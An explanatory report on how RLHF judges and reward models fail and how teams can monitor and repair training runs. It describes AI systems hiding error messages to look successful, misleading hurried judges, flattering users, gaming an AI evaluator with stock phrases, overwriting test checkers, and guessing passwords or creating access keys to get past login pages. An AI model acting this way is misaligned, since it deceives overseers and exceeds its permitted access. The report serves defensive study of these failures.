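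Majority voting reduces random error. If three independent judges are each 75% accurate, all three are right 42% of the time and exactly two are right another 42%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Gains are smaller in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three judges raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, whereas independent errors would have raised it to 81% if the researchers were always right. Using three judges also triples the cost of each item. For training a reward model, single labels on three different pairs can be better value than three labels on the same pair, and the summarization project usually collected only one label per pair.

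Voting does not correct a bias that all the judges share. If every judge likes to see links and nobody clicks on them, three judges will approve a dead link as readily as one, and their agreement will look excellent. When judges share only some of their errors, the panel is still worth fewer independent votes than it has members. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates the number as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The same arithmetic applies to people, although the paper used AI judges. Its 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, so they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

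Training a reward model on many labels averages out random errors, much as voting does. Anthropic's reward model scored 86% on the comparisons where people averaged 75%. But its confident mistakes were all failures of honesty, as in the election item, where it scored a polished falsehood above an admission of ignorance. Training on labels from judges who seldom check facts could have caused these mistakes. The researchers suggest another explanation, that these human-written answers were unlike anything in the model's training data.

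*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects documented failings of human judges. Judges paid per item have a reason to cut corners, and a malicious judge can poison the data. People checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. In a robotics experiment, judges watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping it. More judges would not have helped, because every judge saw the same flat image.

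Detecting a bias that all the judges share requires a judgment from outside the group. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing a model with the same people who trained it shows only that the model has learned to please them.

### Choice blindness

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether judges notice when somebody swaps their verdict. Psychologists call the failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, and most did not notice when the experimenters presented the other face as their choice.

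Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose the better AI answer in 20 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

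In their explanations, people justified the answer in front of them in 21% of the swaps. In 35.5% they wrote something too vague to trace, and in 34.5% they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, without noticing that the text on the screen did not match. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a judge chose carefully.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the labels themselves, because the swap came after the choice and Wu did not ask anyone to judge a pair again. A person may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one tomorrow. Showing judges the same pair twice tests directly whether their choices are consistent.

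AI judges had a related weakness. Wu had 15 models choose between answers and explain why, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models resisted partly because they could reread their own explanations. When they had given only a bare choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to fool, while six still caught nearly every false claim. The models gave in far more often under pressure. When they were told that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the median rate was 91.4% across 13 models, with two excluded because of a coding error. All 15 models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

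To measure how much damage wrong labels do, Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs after reversing a random share of the labels. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. The simple formula has the margin in votes halving at 25%, which is between these two figures.

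Ordinary accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, hardly changed. With 20% of labels reversed, it fell by 2.5 percentage points in the smaller model. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so the gap between the two scores can shrink a lot without affecting it. But the reversed labels also changed the order of some answers. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model ordered about 20% of pairs differently from the version trained on clean labels, although its accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

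Errors on close calls did more harm. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart left it largely intact. People are also least consistent on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in that group, and real judges are unlikely to get them all wrong.

The study has other limits. Its sample of fifty people is small. Professional labelling tools often keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap easier to spot. The reward models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, whereas developers typically use 7 to 70 billion or more, and the larger model tolerated twice as much error. Anthropic's labels were also noisy before Wu reversed any. The 91% is not the share of labels that are wrong, because the study didn't measure how many labels choice blindness corrupts in practice.

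### What to record before trusting a set of labels

A single agreement figure is not enough to go on. Before training on a set of labels, a team should record:

- how it chose the judges, what instructions they had, how long they took, and whether they could declare a tie. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that such instructions normally never leave the lab.
- which version of the policy wrote the outputs, and when people judged them.
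- scores on known-answer items, with easy and hard ones kept apart.
- how many planted errors the judges caught, out of how many, and how often they rejected sound outputs.
- how often judges repeated their verdict with the order reversed, for strong and slight preferences separately.
- raw agreement and kappa before any filtering, and what the filtering removed.
- every individual label, so that a later reader can find the splits that a majority vote hides.
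- how the labels compare with a slower and better-informed check of a random sample.

Judges' standards can also drift over a long project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* checked for this by including, in most batches, comparisons between a summary from a fixed early model and one written by a person. A change in the judges' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the preference stayed roughly constant.

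Repeating 5% of 20,000 quick labels costs $1,300. The slower check costs more per item. Having an expert paid $100 an hour spend ten minutes on each of 200 outputs costs about $3,300. The slower check is also the team's best chance of finding a mistake that all its judges share and nobody thought to test for.

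## Guarding against outputs that only look right

In a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to human judges to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method of Christiano and colleagues, says the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that judges could estimate depth.

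Training strengthened whichever of the hand's movements the judges preferred, and one of those exploited something the judges could not see. Nobody had programmed the hand to fool them, and this could happen even with careful judges.

### How training finds a judge's blind spots

Training makes approved outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the approval. Suppose a policy answers the same hard question many times. Two per cent of its answers are correct, 4% are wrong but convincing, and the other 94% are visibly wrong. The judge gives a reward of 1 to the correct and the convincing answers and 0 to the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe what RLHF does next with a standard, idealized formula:

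new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high reward. If β is 3.85, exp(β) is 47, so each approved answer becomes 47 times as likely relative to a rejected one.

| Kind of answer | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 1 | 25% |
| Wrong but convincing | 4% | 1 | 50% |
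| Visibly wrong | 94% | 0 | 25% |

Training raises approval from 6% to 75% and correctness from 2% to 25%, which looks like success, but it also raises the share of wrong answers that the judge approves from 4 in 98 to two in three. The judge's ability to spot errors hasn't changed. Training has removed most of the wrong answers that the judge could recognize, so the ones that remain are mostly convincing. A false positive rate measured on the starting policy, or with planted errors, may therefore be far too low for the trained policy.

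The outcome is much better on an easy question. If 60% of answers before training are correct and 1% are wrong but convincing, correct answers still outnumber convincing mistakes by 60 to 1 after training. The danger is greatest where a convincing mistake is easier to produce than a correct answer. The formula is a simplification, since real training happens in small steps and can lead to behaviour that the starting policy almost never showed.

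### When the judge sees only part of what happened

The robot's judges had one camera view, and someone judging a software agent may have only a log file, which the agent's own commands help to write. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a judge with such limited observations, who considers which events could have produced them and scores the average value of those possibilities. They prove that RLHF then favours the policy with the highest apparent value, even with unlimited labels.

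Lang and colleagues compare that policy with the one that is truly best, and define two ways in which it can go wrong:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the truly best one, and judges overestimate its results by more.
- Overjustification: the policy makes judges underestimate it less, but does so at the expense of real results. An example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan what comes next.

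Neither definition mentions intentions, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive.

If the best-looking policy is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must lead to more overestimation than the truly best one, less underestimation, or both. Apparent value equals true value plus overestimation minus underestimation. The best-looking policy has higher apparent value but lower true value, so the difference must come from those two errors. The result assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

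Their main example is an agent that has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. The agent can discard any error message from the CUDA installation command by adding a few characters to it. If the installation then fails, the log shows only that the drivers work, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. Suppose the judge thinks these two explanations are equally likely and would deduct one extra point for a hidden failure.

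| What happened | True value | What the log shows about CUDA | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 11 | Success | 11 |
| CUDA fails, error on record | −4 | Error | −4 |
| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | Nothing | −2 |
| Agent stops after the drivers | 1 | Nothing | −2 |

The estimate of −2 is the average of −5 and 1. A hidden failure is really one point worse than an admitted one, but it scores two points higher. If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that always discards error messages appears to be worth 4.5 on average but is really worth 3. An agent that leaves them on record both appears to be and is worth 3.5. Because RLHF selects for apparent value, it picks the agent that hides its failures.

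In this example, the agent gains by hiding a failure as long as the judge's estimated probability that a silent log conceals one stays below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra deduction for hiding. With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so even a judge who thinks a silent log probably conceals a failure will usually reward hiding. Raising r to 5 lowers the threshold to 50%. When Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents on this task, the agents' behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

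Making judges more suspicious creates a different problem. Suppose only 20% of attempts to install CUDA succeed, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. A judge who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure scores stopping at −4.4. An open attempt at installing CUDA is worth −1 on average, and the judge can see that. RLHF then trains the agent to make the attempt, because the record shows that it isn't hiding a failure. This is called overjustification, and here it lowers the real value by two points on average.

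These proofs assume a single, consistent judge who calculates expected values, which no real judge does. The proofs establish which behaviour the reward favours, but not how far an actual training run will move the model towards it.

### An experiment on human judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes outputs harder for people to judge. Besides the programming experiment described earlier, they ran one on reading comprehension. The policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words) and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

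The researchers selected the judges from pools of 45 and 20 recruits after a training round, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice.

The reading experiment used two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers.

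| Experiment | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programs. These rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers cannot explain the rise. Judges in the first row had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

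The judges tried at least as hard after RLHF. Those checking programs spent slightly longer, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that do one job each) and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious errors that judges looked for first. One wrong program passed all four of its judge's tests, and the judge was completely certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. In the reading task, the policy had invented evidence even before RLHF, but that evidence was often irrelevant or inconsistent, whereas after RLHF it supported the answer.

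Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the policies misled judges far less. This suggests that the flawed training reward caused the effect, not reinforcement learning in general.

### What the critique changes

The flaws in that reward were larger than the original paper made clear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

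The policy lacked information too. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the question, and about 88% did not. The policy usually had to guess, so it could improve only its argument. When the critics repeated the training, their policies ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

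They then re-ran the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy now increased along with reward and rose above 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

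The re-run changed several things at once, so the missing text may not account for the whole difference. In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. That fall had been the sign of reward hacking in their copy of the original experiment. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but the new model or prompts stopped the fall even without them. Chandna and colleagues had little computing power and did not test the model and prompts separately.

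They did not repeat the human study or re-run the version with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 24.1-point rise, but the same missing passage affects that version. On programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the policy's programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

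Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They argued that a reward model without the article imitates a person who has three minutes and cannot check a long article. They also said that they had never prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that common training software cuts long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper mentioned none of this. They add that in the earlier research the paper drew on, judges who could not read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

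The reply is a fair defence of the reward model but a weaker one of the policy. A hurried judge is realistic, but a developer who wants correct answers would not normally withhold the text that contains them. Without that text, training can improve little except persuasiveness. This is an extreme case of the hard question in the worked example, where convincing mistakes outnumber correct answers.

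The finding that judges approved more wrong outputs after training still stands, though critics dispute the cause. But the reading results are poor evidence about RLHF in which the policy and the reward model have the information they need, and they give no reason to expect a 24-point rise from an ordinary training run. The programming result is more reliable, although it comes from ten judges and a reward that checked only the two simplest tests. It is good evidence that training against a weak check can lead people to approve more wrong outputs.

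### Agreement with the user

An output can also look right because it tells people what they already think. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's stated or implied belief against the facts or sound judgement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traced part of this behaviour to the preference labels. In comparisons published by Anthropic, judges were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. According to Shapira and colleagues, this held even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering.

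Shapira and colleagues measured how much reward models reflect this preference. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, for instance by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

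They then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where endorsements scored higher and reduced it on the others, so a single average over all prompts could hide the harm. The 30–40% figure comes from public reward models and answers written to specification, so it may not apply to the private reward models of the leading developers.

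For light training, the formula from the worked example gives an estimate of the drift:

change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × gap

Here p is the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the user's mistake, and the gap is the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. For the same gap, a policy that agrees half the time shifts about 13 times as much as one that agrees 2% of the time. A policy that reliably answers correctly is therefore fairly safe from this effect, and tests should focus on the questions it answers inconsistently.

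Judges may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens on Chatbot Arena. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. A team that hires its own judges can easily have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers, which would also test the conjecture.

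A team can measure a judge's preference for agreement in the same way as any other planted error. The team shows judges a question in which the user asserts something false, with one answer that accepts the claim and one that corrects it, and counts how often they pick the first. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the position the user takes, reversing the order of the answers, and scoring agreement separately from correctness. The separate scores matter because an answer can be polite about a mistaken belief without endorsing it.

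### Practical defences

The easiest defence is often to show the judge more. In the robot experiment, a few white lines were enough. In the CUDA example, a log that the agent cannot suppress would remove the advantage of hiding errors, and an honest agent would not have to prove that it hid none. Before training starts, a team should list what the policy can see and change, what the judge can see, and what the reward model can see. Where these lists differ in important ways, training may reward outputs that only look right. The critics' check with GPT-4o is also useful here, because if an informed reader cannot answer the question from the text that the policy gets, the task mostly trains the policy to bluff.

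Lang and colleagues tried a more ambitious remedy by making the training process account for what the judge cannot see. In simulations, this method found the best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of those successes to luck, and the method needed an exact description of the judge's beliefs. Nobody has such a description for a real person, so showing the judge the error message is better where possible.

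Judges also need time to use the evidence. At 250 words a minute, reading one of the passages in the study by Wen and colleagues takes about 15 minutes, and the judges had three. At $30 an hour, allowing 18 minutes for each judgement would raise the cost of a label from $1.50 to $9, and the cost of 20,000 labels from $30,000 to $180,000. Few teams will pay that for every label, but they can give judges the full time on a random sample and compare the results with quick verdicts on the same outputs to see how much accuracy they lose by rushing. Extra time doesn't help when evidence is missing from the screen, and judges who lack the skill to use the evidence may need aids such as AI critics or debate.

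Another defence is to reward the policy for admitting that it does not know or has failed. This reward has to exceed the average reward for bluffing, which rises as judges get worse at spotting wrong answers. Suppose an approved answer gets 1 and a rejected one gets 0. The average reward for a wrong answer is then the judges' false positive rate, which rose from 0.41 before training to 0.65 afterwards in the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model. A reward of 0.5 for admitting ignorance would have been higher than that average before training but lower by the end. A reward of 0.7 would have been higher throughout, but if judges approve every correct answer, it would also have discouraged early attempts with less than about an even chance of being right. The reward for admitting ignorance therefore needs adjusting as the false positive rate changes.

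Judges should also be able to admit uncertainty without losing money. In the programming experiment, a fully confident verdict paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" paid $2. A judge with no idea could earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues chose these rates to discourage judges from staying undecided, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. Payments for oversight should instead encourage judges to say when they are unsure, because those outputs most need a second look.

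None of this shows whether judges can still judge outputs accurately once training is under way. To check, a team can repeat Wen and colleagues' comparison. The team collects questions with known answers, has both the starting policy and the current one answer them, and mixes the outputs so that judges cannot tell which policy wrote each one. It then compares the false positive rates on the questions that both policies got wrong. A hundred wrong answers from each policy are usually enough to detect a rise from 30% to 48%, and judging them costs about $3,300 at $16.67 per expert judgement. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take nearly 1,400 wrong answers from each.

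If approval has risen but the share of correct answers has not, the team should change the judging conditions before collecting more labels.

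## Watching a training run and repairing the reward

A team can catch a reward that goes wrong partway through a run by regularly comparing it with the verdicts of better judges. The team then has to repair the reward and sometimes the policy. The costs below assume an expert who is paid $100 an hour and takes ten minutes per judgement.

1. Hold back a set. Before training starts, people choose a few hundred prompts that training will never use, pick the best available judges and write their instructions. Where a prompt has one right answer, an expert writes it down.
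2. Track two scores. At regular intervals, the current policy answers the held-back prompts and the judges score the new answers. Scoring 200 answers takes about 33 hours and costs $3,300. An engineer plots the result beside the training reward.
3. Read samples. Someone reads outputs from the run itself, especially the highest-rewarded ones, because training pushes the policy towards those. Reading 100 takes about 17 hours.
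4. Diagnose the fault. Ordinary judges and better-informed judges both assess the suspicious outputs, and the team compares their verdicts with the reward.
5. Repair the reward. Depending on the fault, judges relabel outputs, designers rewrite the instructions or rubric, or engineers patch a loophole.
6. Roll back or retrain. Someone with authority over the schedule decides whether to return to an earlier saved copy of the policy, which wastes the computing time spent since.
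7. Test again. Judges score fresh outputs, and readers look for new faults as well as the old one.

The two scores in step 2 need a common scale, since a reward of 2 can't be interpreted by itself. One solution is to have judges compare the current policy's answer with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. If the reward model scores the new answer three points higher, it predicts a 95% chance that a judge will prefer that answer. If judges prefer such answers only 70% of the time, the reward exaggerates the improvement. With 200 comparisons, chance can move the judges' figure by about six percentage points either way, so a small dip is not yet a reason to stop the run.

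### Why the reward and the real quality diverge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as a policy is optimized harder against a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. As they optimized a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

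They measured optimization by how far the policy had moved from the starting model, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, the calculation divides the answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting model, then takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is 0 if the policy hasn't changed. The curves use its square root, d.

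The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a choice among 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward, measured as the gain over the starting model, follows

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain at d = 3 is 3 × (1 − 0.3) = 2.1. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.6 at d = 8, and reaches zero at d = 10. Past that point the answers are worse than the starting model's, even though the reward model's scores for them are higher than ever.

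These coefficients make the arithmetic easy, but best-of-n would have to choose among about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5. The researchers fitted the formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers. Its predictions held when they tested it on choices among up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

Reinforcement learning gave a different curve:

true reward = d(α − β log d)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and disappears at d = 7.4. In general, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance under this formula, and at twice the peak distance under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

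Random error in the reward model explains part of the divergence. If each score is the true reward plus an error, and the errors vary as much as the true reward does, then an answer with a very high score probably has high quality and an error in its favor. On average, only half of its apparent advantage is real. But errors of this kind would only slow the improvement. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse on the unusual outputs that strong optimization finds.

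In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from that model, the policy was no better than it would have been without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped, but making four passes over the same labels did not.

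Later tests have supported the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward, and the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the typical error of a simple quadratic.

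Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much further a team can safely optimize against a reward model trained on more labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that square root, as their theory suggests, going from 20,000 labels to 80,000 raises the peak by only about 7%. The safe KL divergence grows with the logarithm itself, so quadrupling the labels would justify only about 1.4 more units of divergence.

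Their data don't establish the exact formula, since the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. But growth in proportion to the number of labels fitted badly, so returns diminish steeply under either formula. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or actual policy training. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated the gold model as always right, so their results leave out the judges' blind spots. A team should therefore use its held-back score to find the peak, and use the curves mainly as a reason to expect one.

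### A collapse late in training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems without showing it the right answers. An AI evaluator read each solution and answered "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model being trained also acted as the evaluator.

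At first this worked about as well as a reward based on the answer key. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. The researchers kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was still going well.

Reading the outputs showed that the solutions had become formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others used empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The model had apparently learned to exploit the evaluator's tendency to agree.

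Adding three other models as evaluators and averaging their verdicts made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The policy found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. Stopping early would have avoided the damage, but the evaluator would still have been easy to fool. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts kept accuracy stable, and with 1% accuracy declined only slightly.

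Even a few trustworthy answers may therefore be worth paying for. In the worked budget's run, covering 1% of the prompts takes 640 answers if no prompt repeats. At ten minutes of an expert's time each, they would cost about $10,700. The experiment used one small model and problems with a single numerical answer, so it gives little idea of how many reference answers an open-ended task would need.

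### Finding and repairing the fault

A team can see from a gap between the two scores that something is wrong, but not which repair will help. To find out, the team usually has to give the suspicious outputs from step 3 to two groups of judges, one working in normal conditions and one with more time and evidence.

| What the checks find | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges reject outputs that the reward model scores highly | The reward model mispredicts its judges | Label current outputs, including the bad high scorers, and retrain the reward model |
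| Ordinary judges approve, but better-informed judges reject | The judges cannot see the problem | Change the judging conditions, then relabel |
| Better-informed judges follow the instructions and approve, but the designers object | The instructions or rubric ask for the wrong thing | Rewrite them and relabel the affected items |
| The policy earns reward through a file, password or tool it should not have used | The training task has a loophole | Close the loophole or remove the task |

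A quick patch, such as subtracting points for a stock phrase, may just teach the policy to use a different phrase. Penalizing what the policy writes in its reasoning is riskier, because the policy may keep taking a shortcut but stop mentioning it.

After the team repairs the reward, a policy that has learned a shortcut will keep using it until further training removes it, and some of what it learned may persist in situations the repaired reward never covers. Returning to a copy saved before the scores diverged avoids this, but the team must then repeat the later training steps. The team should save copies often enough to have this option.

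*Steering RL Training* offers a clear standard for testing a repair. It describes an open training environment in which a small model can solve programming problems or overwrite the function that checks its solutions. A repair succeeds if the repaired model cheats no more often than a model trained without the loophole and solves the problems at least as well. The second condition rules out repairs that stop the cheating by making the model worse at programming.

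### How laboratories review their training runs

In a large run, serious faults can be too rare to find by reading outputs at random. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that the model obtained reward by cheating in about 0.06% of its attempts at a large family of programming tasks during training. At that rate, the worked budget's run of about a million outputs would contain about 600 rewarded cheats, but a person would have to read about 5,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

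Anthropic therefore has AI models screen the episodes first. One classifier samples episodes at every training step, looks for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and judges whether each attempt was rewarded. The 0.06% rate of rewarded attempts is the lowest among the models compared; the others ranged from 0.12% to 0.44%. The classifier flagged attempts far more often, in roughly 20–28% of episodes on the tasks that recent models shared, though Anthropic notes that whether such behaviour is bad often depends on context.

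A second classifier flags final reports that contradict what the model did. It flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes on a shared set of tasks, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates may be higher.

People reading transcripts found a more serious problem. In part of the training, the model operated a simulated computer through its screen. Some of these tasks opened at a login page but gave the model no password. The model earned more reward when it got past the page anyway, by guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in extreme cases, by creating new access keys. Anthropic explains that classifiers struggle with such tasks because it is often unclear what should count as cheating.

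Anthropic then built a test from similar tasks that had not shown this fault in training. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the password every time, and in about 20% of attempts it tried something more drastic. Anthropic concludes that the habit had spread beyond the faulty tasks. But all of Anthropic's released models also guessed passwords every time, so the test cannot show how much of the habit came from this training run.

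An audit of all the simulated settings, called computer-use environments, found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Anthropic removed those environments from future runs until it can improve them, and added tasks that discourage cheating. Its earlier checks had missed the loopholes because it had tested new environments with older models that were not capable enough to find some of the tricks, and had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions.

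Other laboratories have published less detail. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that summarize text in stages. OpenAI describes monitoring complete records of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its chain of thought. It also describes an alignment test that can block a model before employees use it.

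Automatic screening reduces how much people have to read but does not eliminate it. A Google DeepMind team ran AI raters over 50,000 user prompts and the model's responses, and noted that many of the flags were probably false alarms. Anthropic's wider alignment assessment of a single model included expert review of hundreds of transcripts and took many person-days.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, noticeably more sycophantic, even though the update's main measurements looked good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

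The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

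Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and it released the update.

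The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users vote for flattery, training on their votes will produce more of it, and the test will show an improvement. The expert testers were a more independent check, and their impressions were a reason to read more conversations before the release.

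OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the harm within hours. Removing the trained behaviour required a different model, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

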